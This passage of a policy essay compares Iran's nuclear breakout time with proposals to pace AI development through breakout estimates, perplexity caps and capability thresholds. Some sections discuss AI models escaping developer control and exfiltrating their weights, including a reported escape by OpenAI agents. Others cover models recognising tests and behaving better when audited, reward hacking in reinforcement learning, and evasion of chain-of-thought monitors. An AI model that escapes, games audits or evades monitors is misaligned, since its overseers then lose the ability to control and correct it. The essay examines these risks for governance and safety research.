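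FPRI's objection to capping the centrifuges' total output instead of their number mattered less, because the final agreement limited the number of centrifuges for the first ten years. Negotiators had discussed enforcing an output cap by slowing the machines or restricting their supply of uranium gas, and Iran could have reversed either measure.

The objection about location was more serious. FPRI expected Iran to attempt a breakout at Fordow, even if that took longer, because the plant was deep underground, where air strikes might not reach. The agreement removed uranium from Fordow but left about 1,000 centrifuges in place, and Iran resumed enrichment there in November 2019. FPRI seems to have overestimated how well the plant would withstand an American attack, but it was right that Iran could return to it. The last of the seven objections, described earlier, was FPRI's doubt that more time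 to respond would help much.

*Uranium* judged that Iran was unlikely to make material for a single bomb at a declared plant, because the IAEA would notice quickly. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) adds that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and rushed to build a bomb. The one-year estimate, the best-known figure in the negotiations, therefore described a route that Iran had good reason to avoid. The estimate was still useful, since closing off the easy route forces a government to take a harder one. Defense One notes that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer than one using everything Iran had. But forcing Iran to rely on secret sites helps less as centrifuges improve, because a hidden plant can then be smaller and harder to find.

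The Arms Control Association supported the agreement but thought that attention to breakout time encouraged people to look for a technical solution to a political decision. Limits could delay a bomb, but they could not erase what Iranian scientists already knew. US intelligence had judged that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits, so other governments had some chance of influencing them. The Association wanted to combine the limits with talks on regional security and investment in Iran's economy. Even with a correct estimate, a government could meet its target for breakout time and still neglect the reasons Iran might want a bomb.

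### From twelve months to days

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying. In January 2019, the US director of national intelligence still assessed Iran's breakout time at about 12 months, as the negotiators had intended. A good estimate had helped them reach the agreement, but it gave neither side a reason to keep it once the US government had decided it was a bad one.

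Iran started to exceed the limits in July 2019. It told the IAEA about each step in advance and said it would return to compliance if it received the promised sanctions relief. By June 2020 its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. According to Lincy and Milhollin, Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. At 60 percent, over nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapon grade is done.

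Inspectors were losing access over the same period. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement's extra monitoring measures and withheld the recordings from centrifuge factories. In June 2022 it made the IAEA remove monitoring equipment from those factories and other sites. The IAEA reinstalled some cameras in 2023, but inspectors could not see the recordings. Analysts could still calculate the breakout time of the declared plants because the IAEA continued to inspect them, but they knew less and less about how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere.

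In September 2023 the Institute put breakout time at 12 days, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023). The Institute found that breakout time had shortened even though Iran had recently slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock. Just before the June 2025 strikes, Iran could have made enough material for one bomb within days, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that making enough material for five bombs would take about a week, a theoretical minimum that assumed every known centrifuge ran without trouble.

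The danger this posed depended on how quickly inspectors would detect a breakout. The Arms Control Association stresses that they still had regular access to the enrichment plants and would have noticed a move to weapon grade. That is probably true, but Lincy and Milhollin point out that inspectors no longer had daily access. When breakout takes a week, a few days between visits can be most of that time. Even if inspectors had detected a breakout immediately, there would have been no time for the 30-day dispute procedure.

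Iran did not dash for a weapon, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a public US intelligence assessment from 2025 that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". Breakout time had fallen from a year to days without Iran's leaders deciding to build one. The short breakout time still had consequences. According to PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, Israel decided to strike because it saw Iran's capabilities as a growing threat to its existence.

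### Estimating without inspectors

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and American officials immediately disagreed about what the strikes had achieved. Trump said Iran's nuclear capabilities had been "totally obliterated", while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore them in three to four months. The assessments differed partly because people meant different things by recovery. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, suggested that Iran could have "a few cascades" (linked groups of centrifuges) running within months. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that Iran had been operating more than a hundred cascades in May 2025 and would take far longer to return to that level.

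Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites and, as of November 2026, had not let them return. The IAEA's last estimate put the highly enriched stock at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot determine the stock's current size, composition or location.

Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency admits it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency's report also mentions regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the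 tunnels where Iran is thought to store its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency fears Iran may be moving some of that uranium toward the plant.

At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had told member states the day before that it had no guarantee inspectors' findings would not be used for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. This argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but the problem is real, because inspectors need to know where uranium is stored to verify an agreement, and an air force needs the same information to plan a strike.

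Diplomacy has not restored access. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two governments agreed a memorandum. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for temporary sanctions waivers. The Arms Control Association says the memorandum ended the war, but the November report in The Jerusalem Post described the two countries as still at war and the talks as deadlocked. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. Iran says its enriched uranium will not leave the country.

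US intelligence agencies still estimate how long Iran would need to build a complete bomb, a later end point than breakout. Middle East Eye (2026), citing Reuters, reports that their estimate was three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and nine months to a year afterwards, and that two months of war in 2026 had not changed the later estimate. The Institute was more optimistic about the effect of the bombing. In May 2026 it concluded that the loss of facilities and key personnel had seriously set back Iran's ability to make weapons, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026).

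The ordinary breakout calculation is less reliable because analysts don't know how many centrifuges Iran can run, and they would have to divide by that number. They still know roughly how well each type of centrifuge performs, and they have a nearly 18-month-old figure for the uranium stockpile. FDD's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* argues that the strikes ended the threat of a near-term breakout, at least temporarily, because Iran has no operating enrichment plants for the first time since 2006. If that is right, breakout time now includes however long Iran would need to rebuild one. If a few hundred machines survived and are running at a hidden site, breakout time could be quite short, since most of the enrichment work on the 60 percent uranium is already done. Analysts can calculate a time for either case, but without inspectors they have little basis for choosing between them.

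Some experts instead forecast whether Iran will get a nuclear weapon. In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), the physicist James Acton puts the chance of this happening within three years at 50 percent. That forecast requires a judgement about what Iran's leaders will decide, which breakout estimates were designed to leave out.

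## The case for setting AI limits by breakout time

The negotiators with Iran decided how much warning they wanted and worked back to the number of centrifuges that would give it. Some writers on AI policy want governments to limit AI development in the same way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defined breakout time for AI as the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of capability. Barnett and Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. They argued that countries could keep each other's AI in check by threatening sabotage only if they could detect and respond to a secret advance within that time. They did not specify how long breakout time needed to be.

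A proposal posted online in September 2026 gives an answer of at least two to three years. Its author wrote it quickly to publish it before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping late that month. The author concedes that parts of it are underspecified, but the main idea is clear enough to test.

### A safe model can be too close to a dangerous one

A pause in AI development needs a limit. Governments could freeze every company at its current level, or let the slower ones catch up with the leader before stopping. They could also forbid a particular dangerous capability or cap computing power. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a cap on computing power. Under that draft, authorities would monitor training runs above 10²² computational operations and forbid any above 10²⁴.

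None of these limits directly controls how far a permitted model is from a dangerous one. A ban on dangerous models would allow a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon and cannot improve itself without human help. But if a well-funded team could use that model to build a dangerous one in four months, and governments would need eight months to detect and stop the team, permitting the model was already a mistake. The September proposal would set the limit lower, so that even a skilled team with ample resources would need long enough to build a dangerous model from a permitted one that others could catch it first.

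Wohlstetter made much the same argument about plutonium in 1976. It may be stronger for AI, because researchers use existing models to build better ones. According to the September proposal, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capability should take less time than going from 60 to 80. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar assumption in an economic model where the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A regulator who set the limit at the halfway mark, expecting nine months' warning, would get about three.

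### Working back from the danger

The first step is to choose what counts as dangerous, and the proposal names two end points. One is full recursive self-improvement, meaning that an AI system can build better successors without human help. The other is the ability to carry out a biological attack on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus. A cheating team would break the rules as soon as it passed the permitted limit, but breakout time would run until it reached one of these end points. Iran, too, could have violated its limits long before it had the material for a bomb.

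The self-improvement end point is cautious. The author ultimately fears that AI will take control away from people, and a system that had just become able to improve itself would not yet have done that. The biological end point is harder to place, because a model can give an attacker some help long before that help is decisive. It might also come first, in which case it would determine the limit and forecasts of self-improvement would matter much less.

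The next step is to find a combination of permitted models and permitted chips that gives the target breakout time. A team with fewer chips makes slower progress, so an agreement could allow a better model if it allowed fewer chips. In the proposal's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with some maximum number of chips per organisation might give the same breakout time as permitting an older model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0, with twice as many. Negotiators could calculate the comparable trade-off between centrifuges and uranium in Iran because they knew how much work each centrifuge did. The factor of two in the AI example is only an illustration, and the proposal gives no method for calculating the real figure.

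Limiting chips stops helping if a dangerous training run needs so few that a team could hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable*, estimate that a pause is enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent. The estimate depends on how much hidden computing power authorities could find, and active concealment might raise the threshold. If a dangerous run needed only 5,000 chips, a team might assemble them in secret however low the official cap was.

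### A limit that can move

The September proposal treats the first limit as a starting point. An agreement would ban research into more efficient training methods, but the author expects some of it to continue illegally and the results to leak. In the author's example, the best permitted model is Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7. Someone then leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient. The authority running the pause should consider ordering the destruction of Model 8's weights and lowering the limit to Model 7. (The author notes that efficiency and capability do not really convert one for one.)

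If someone published the weights of a model above the limit, nobody could recall them, so the authority would instead reduce the number of chips each organisation may hold. Everyone could then start from a more capable model, but with fewer chips they would improve it more slowly.

This flexibility is probably the best part of the design. According to *An International Agreement* (2025), the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at a fixed cap would achieve what initially needed nine times as much computing power. MIRI's draft points out that if an agreement limits only computing power or only algorithms, progress can continue through the other. A limit defined by breakout time gives regulators a reason to tighten the rules when this happens, and some idea of how much.

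It would also be hard to accept, because a company that had built its business on Model 8 could lose the model if a stranger leaked a method. That risk would give the company or its government a reason to keep a hidden copy. The Iran agreement fixed its limits in advance, so Iran at least knew what it was accepting.

### Why longer than Iran's year

The proposal's preferred breakout time is one year, because that would give "somewhat sluggish human institutions" time to react and because many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The proposal describes this figure as somewhat arbitrary. The one-year figure in the Iran agreement was also somewhat arbitrary, but analysts could at least estimate roughly how long inspection and the dispute procedure would take. The AI proposal has no similar breakdown for detection and response.

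The second and third years are a margin for error. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. In both cases the true time is a third of the estimate. If the margin is meant to cover an error of that size, a two-year target is too short because it could leave only eight months, so by the author's reasoning the target should be three years.

But the factor of three is not based on any record of past errors. Albright and Burkhard could base their range for Iran on measurements, while the range of two to three years for AI reflects how unsure the author feels. That uncertainty is a legitimate reason for caution, but another informed person could feel twice or half as sure, and the proposal includes no method for deciding whose estimate is better.

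The author also argues for a longer target because AI progress speeds itself up, whereas every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since enrichment is also uneven, with most of the work coming early. The difference is that physicists know exactly how that work is distributed and can correct for it.

Acceleration is a reason for a longer target only because it magnifies mistakes. A good estimate of breakout time would already allow for the acceleration itself. If most of the remaining time lies just above the permitted limit, a regulator who slightly underestimates a model's capabilities could lose much of the warning time. So the two reasons given for a longer target are largely the same one, that nobody can yet estimate breakout time well.

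### Which models would have to go

The author thinks full self-improvement is only one to two years away at current rates of progress. If so, freezing AI at its present level would not give two to three years of breakout time unless governments also cut the number of chips each organisation could use. The author's gut instinct is that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author doesn't believe GPT-6 can improve itself without help, but expects it to speed up research towards that ability. The author thinks permitting GPT-6 would not be absurd, but would leave less room for error.

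The result depends heavily on the end point. *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene. Superintelligence comes after self-improvement, so the two dates are compatible. But a regulator who used superintelligence as the end point could have concluded in September 2026 that existing models already met a three-year target and that nobody needed to delete anything.

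Destroying the leading models could set back competitors as well as the companies that own them, because competitors often train their own models on the leading models' outputs, a shortcut called distillation. But deletion can push everyone back only as far as the best model with published weights, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding those months to the one or two years gives 18 to 32 months to full self-improvement. That might meet a two-year target but not a three-year one, so the remaining time would have to come from limits on chips.

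This sum is not really a breakout time either, because the forecast of one to two years describes an entire industry working at its current pace with all its chips. A secret team under an agreement would have a small fraction of those chips and would have to hide, but it would also be retracing steps others had already taken, which is usually faster than finding them. The proposal requires an estimate of how long such a team would take under a given set of rules, but does not include one. Barnett and Scher list several of the necessary inputs as open research questions, including how long a state would need to build a covert data centre and how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip as good as the H100.

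Barnett and Scher also thought that countries might have to give up existing models, because if a model can automate AI research, breakout time may be very short even with limited computing power. They compared dismantling AI infrastructure to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed ships, but warned that verifying a rollback of models "appears difficult". An inspector can see that a battleship is gone, but a copy of a model could survive on a disk. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because a government that kept a copy would have a much shorter breakout time than others believed.

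Governments showed little sign in 2026 of agreeing to anything this demanding. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts did not expect the two leaders to agree even to a slowdown. The leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### What carries over to an escape

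The September proposal is about development time, and neither of its end points is the ability to escape a developer's control. A model it permits could still break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The central idea carries over. A developer should act while the timing condition still holds. If it waits to improve security until a model can copy out its own weights, it has waited too long, just as a government has if it waits for a dangerous model to exist. An adjustable limit also makes sense here, because a company should tighten its restrictions immediately if it discovers a flaw in its security or finds that a model is better at hacking than earlier tests suggested. Deletion works too, and is easier to check, since a company can search its own backups more thoroughly than a foreign government's.

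The trade-off between models and chips mostly does not apply to escape. Training a better model takes an enormous number of chips, but copying its weights takes almost none. An agreement that halved every company's chips could therefore lengthen development time considerably without changing the time needed to copy out the weights. Scarce chips might make it harder for an escaped model to find somewhere to run, though it would need relatively few.

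A team building AI gets faster as its models improve, whereas a model trying to escape keeps roughly the abilities it started with. Its successor may be much better at escaping, so a developer would need a new estimate of breakout time for each model.

There is also no reason for the target to be a year or more. The author chose that length for institutions that meet once a year, not for a developer's engineers. A target for escape time would have to depend on how quickly those engineers could notice the attempt and cut off access. If they failed, threats and sanctions that might persuade a government to abandon a secret project would be of little use against a running copy. Barnett and Scher ask, as a question for emergency planning, how the world would shut down a highly capable system that had exfiltrated itself, and they suggest computer worms as a possible analogy.

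The proposal could still be useful after an escape if other groups obtained the model. They would be in much the same position as if the developer had published the weights, and the authority could respond by cutting the number of chips each organisation may hold. The lower limit would slow anyone trying to build something more dangerous from the escaped model, but it would not recover the copies.

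## The case against a time estimate

The September proposal depends on breakout times that nobody can yet estimate well. AI companies and regulators have mostly set limits on what a model is able to do, without estimating how long anyone would need to build a more dangerous one. Other critics object to the nuclear comparison itself, because they think AI lacks the features that made nuclear technology possible to control.

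### Safeguards tied to measured ability

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons when it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" threshold covers abilities that create a new kind of threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. Safeguards at this stage matter because a model can escape before release.

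*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Every policy studied for the first edition, in August 2024, included capability thresholds. By December 2025 more companies had published policies, and nine of the twelve used thresholds. Regulators have taken up the idea too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do.

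The main advantage of testing against a threshold is that a company can test a model it has already built. To estimate breakout time, it would have to guess how skilled a hidden team was and how many chips the team had. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a two-stage process that its members typically follow and that requires no forecasts. They first test whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

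Most companies still define their thresholds in words. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because the understanding of these risks is still developing, while xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. A phrase like "meaningful" help leaves room for an evaluator's judgement, which is reasonable when the science is at an early stage, but a company that doesn't want to find that its new model has crossed a threshold could also interpret the phrase in its own favour.

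The policies cover escape less well than they cover weapons. METR found that the most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that only some companies evaluate autonomous replication. Magic is the only one of the twelve whose policy lists replication by name as a danger, although Google DeepMind lists misalignment, and xAI and Naver list loss of control. OpenAI's early framework included replication under model autonomy, but Version 2's three categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model good enough at hacking to break out would probably reach the cybersecurity threshold anyway. All twelve companies expect to update their policies, so some of these details may have changed since December 2025.

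### Keeping a buffer below the threshold

A company that discovers a dangerous ability only after a model has acquired it may have no time to improve its security. Most companies therefore test for warning signs at lower levels of ability. According to METR, the companies' policies call for stronger protection of the weights as a model approaches a threshold, and nine of the twelve specify when to test, typically before release, during training and after release. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, because a model that is underestimated is closer to the threshold than its results show. The EU code also requires each company to define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached.

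How big a buffer a company needs depends on how fast its models are improving:

buffer > rate of progress × (time to the next test + time to prepare safeguards) + error in the test

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and would need three more months to finish a security upgrade. If its models gain one point a month on some ability scale, it needs a buffer of six points, plus an allowance for error. If the rate of progress doubles, it needs twelve points plus the allowance. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already use risk forecasts to plan their safeguards, because some safeguards take much longer to build than others.

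A company doesn't need this calculation if it is willing to halt training at the threshold until the upgrade is finished, because it then doesn't matter when it would otherwise have crossed. This seems to me the best argument for thresholds over time estimates, and eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development. But the argument only works for a company that keeps its promise to halt. Breakout time was designed for the case of Iran, where other governments worried about what would happen if Iran broke its promises.

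### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies share a threshold and measure it with a single number. The idea came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict.

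Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, researchers take the probability it gave to the token that did come next and average the logarithms over a large test text:

loss = −average of log(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

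*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists several advantages that Pachocki sees in perplexity. It sums up broad ability in one number, and models don't reach the top of the scale as they do on ordinary benchmarks. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before the second stage, which may be riskier.

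OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a log-perplexity of 0.761 on a test set made from OpenAI's own code, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Pachocki also predicts that models will become harder to audit and will more often recognise when they are being tested. Developers would therefore agree on a limit and stay below it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

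Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the plan on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not propose a first limit, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

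The plan has no deadline. Developers would wait at the limit until the milestone was met, whether that took three months or five years. The September proposal instead focuses on how long a cheating team would need to get from the limit to something dangerous, a question OpenAI's plan doesn't answer.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

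The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, developed by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures:

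| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. This makes loss a poor basis for a safety limit, since a regulator needs to know the most a model could do.

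Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by adjusting their training so that a model's loss looked worse while the finished product stayed just as good. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so this would cost developers almost nothing. To score badly on a broad test of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect subtler ones, as well as honest disagreement about what counts as a trick.

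The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic runs thousands of such training tasks, so a few flawed ones are hard to avoid. Kaplan also reports that among four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated audits, with scores for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. The largest model was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit.

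OpenAI has reason to worry more about pretraining because it has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The disagreement is partly about detection time, and neither company has shown how the two effects balance.

Companies would also have trouble comparing their perplexity numbers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token, so a careless comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set, and that seems right. Perplexity also misses the effect of reinforcement learning, which is harder to fix. Larsen and colleagues think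 current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better systems despite the cap.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. This matters because Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model, so an evaluator who saw only released models would have missed the highest-scoring one.

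### How forecasts bring time back

A developer that replaces a time limit with a limit on ability still has to think about time. By OpenAI's own figures, its unreleased November model has a log-perplexity of 0.732, which is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's danger range (0.70). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The gap would take nearly a year and a half to close at the older rate, and about two and a half months at the newer one. A company that needed six months to develop better monitoring would have plenty of time at the older rate, but would have to stop and wait at the newer one.

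These are straight-line projections from a short record, and a given fall in loss may not bring the same gain in ability each time. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as its loss had improved. Capability scores also change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Someone projecting the earlier trend from that point would have expected any later threshold to take almost twice as long to reach as it did.

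A fixed limit can also become less safe while every company obeys it. Under a cap on perplexity, researchers would go on finding better training methods, even if they couldn't use them to train a model beyond the cap. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, either could very quickly reach the level AI would have reached without a cap. A test of the permitted models would give the same result in the third year as in the first, even though developing a dangerous model from them would take less time. A good estimate of breakout time, if anyone could make one, would show the change.

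Larsen and colleagues still support the cap. They think the months gained now are probably worth more than the months lost to faster progress later, and some of the overhang might never be used if governments lifted the cap gradually. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into better training methods, as the September proposal would.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new internal model for AI research, and Kaplan supports this. The wait would let evaluators finish their tests before the model could help build its successor. Choosing the number of days requires estimating how long the tests take and how much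 a model could speed up research in the meantime.

For escape, thresholds have a different limitation because they describe a model, while escape time also depends on the company that holds it. Two companies could have equally capable models on the same side of every threshold but face very different risks if one could cut off a server within minutes and the other left its logs unread over weekends. Safety policies partly deal with this by tying security standards to thresholds, and METR found commitments to protect the weights in eleven of the twelve policies. A security standard specifies which protections to install, but the company would still have to work out whether they would delay an escape long enough for it to be stopped.

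### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics also object to the nuclear comparison more broadly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) responds to people such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who have cited the IAEA as a model for AI. The article accepts that AI may be dangerous but argues that it differs from nuclear technology in three ways that matter for controlling it.

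AI is useful for far more things than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Companies and governments use AI for ordinary work of every kind, so they would lose much more under strict limits. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, scarce materials that suppliers can withhold. One crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

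*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) makes a related case. It emphasises that AI is software. Other countries can fairly easily notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, but once a developer publishes a model, very little can stop it from spreading. Private companies also dominate the field. In 2023 they built 51 notable models and governments built two, so an agreement between governments would have to bind many firms with good commercial reasons to look for loopholes.

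They also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, and that AI does not. A model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but the nuclear line is less clear than they suggest. A country that buys reactor fuel from abroad is easy to distinguish from one that makes bombs, but Iran made its own fuel, and the centrifuges that enriched uranium for reactors could have gone on to enrich it for weapons. Negotiators turned to breakout time because they could not simply ban the dangerous equipment. The lack of a clear line in AI is therefore a reason to want such an estimate, though it doesn't make one easier to produce.

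The gradual increase in AI's value is a more serious problem for estimates of development time. For Iran, analysts could estimate the time needed to produce an agreed weight of uranium. If AI only ever becomes a little more useful and a little more dangerous, people can dispute any end point, and a small change in its definition could move the estimate by months. Escape is less exposed to this objection because a copy of a model either is or isn't running on somebody else's computers, although people disagree about which event should count as an escape.

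Both essays recommend other models for governing AI. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero suggest rules of behaviour, and cite the agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Countries could use a similar arrangement to announce large training runs. These ideas are sensible, and none conflicts with estimating breakout time. A government could reject an "IAEA for AI" and still want to know how soon a rival might build a dangerous system. AI Frontiers says that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up", and to use that window well, the country has to estimate how long it will last.

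### What governments can count

The usual answer to the point about plutonium is that AI needs chips, and Klyman and Piliero accept this. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised processors, only a few countries can make them, and in 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have already moved many advanced Nvidia chips into China, and that Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Both points weaken control over who gets chips, but they are less of a problem for an estimate of development time. The estimate could allow for smuggled chips, much as analysts allowed for hidden centrifuges, if someone knew roughly how many chips had been smuggled.

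Chips inside a cooperating company are easier to count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing in chip-hours and record what each job was for. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut research into new capabilities from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent. They admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version of these records, but think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That figure is their own estimate, and nobody has yet tried the system at scale. Even an error several times larger would be small next to the uncertainty about how many chips a dangerous training run needs.

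However, the size of a single training run has become a worse guide. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to 机器之心. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that number in any one run. But companies still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so their total stock of chips should limit how fast they can develop better models.

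Counting chips is much less useful for estimating escape time, because neither copying a finished model nor running it would be noticeable in a national inventory of data centres. The critics' point about software is almost entirely right here. The closest equivalent to a scarce material is the file of weights, which the developer can guard only until someone else has a copy.

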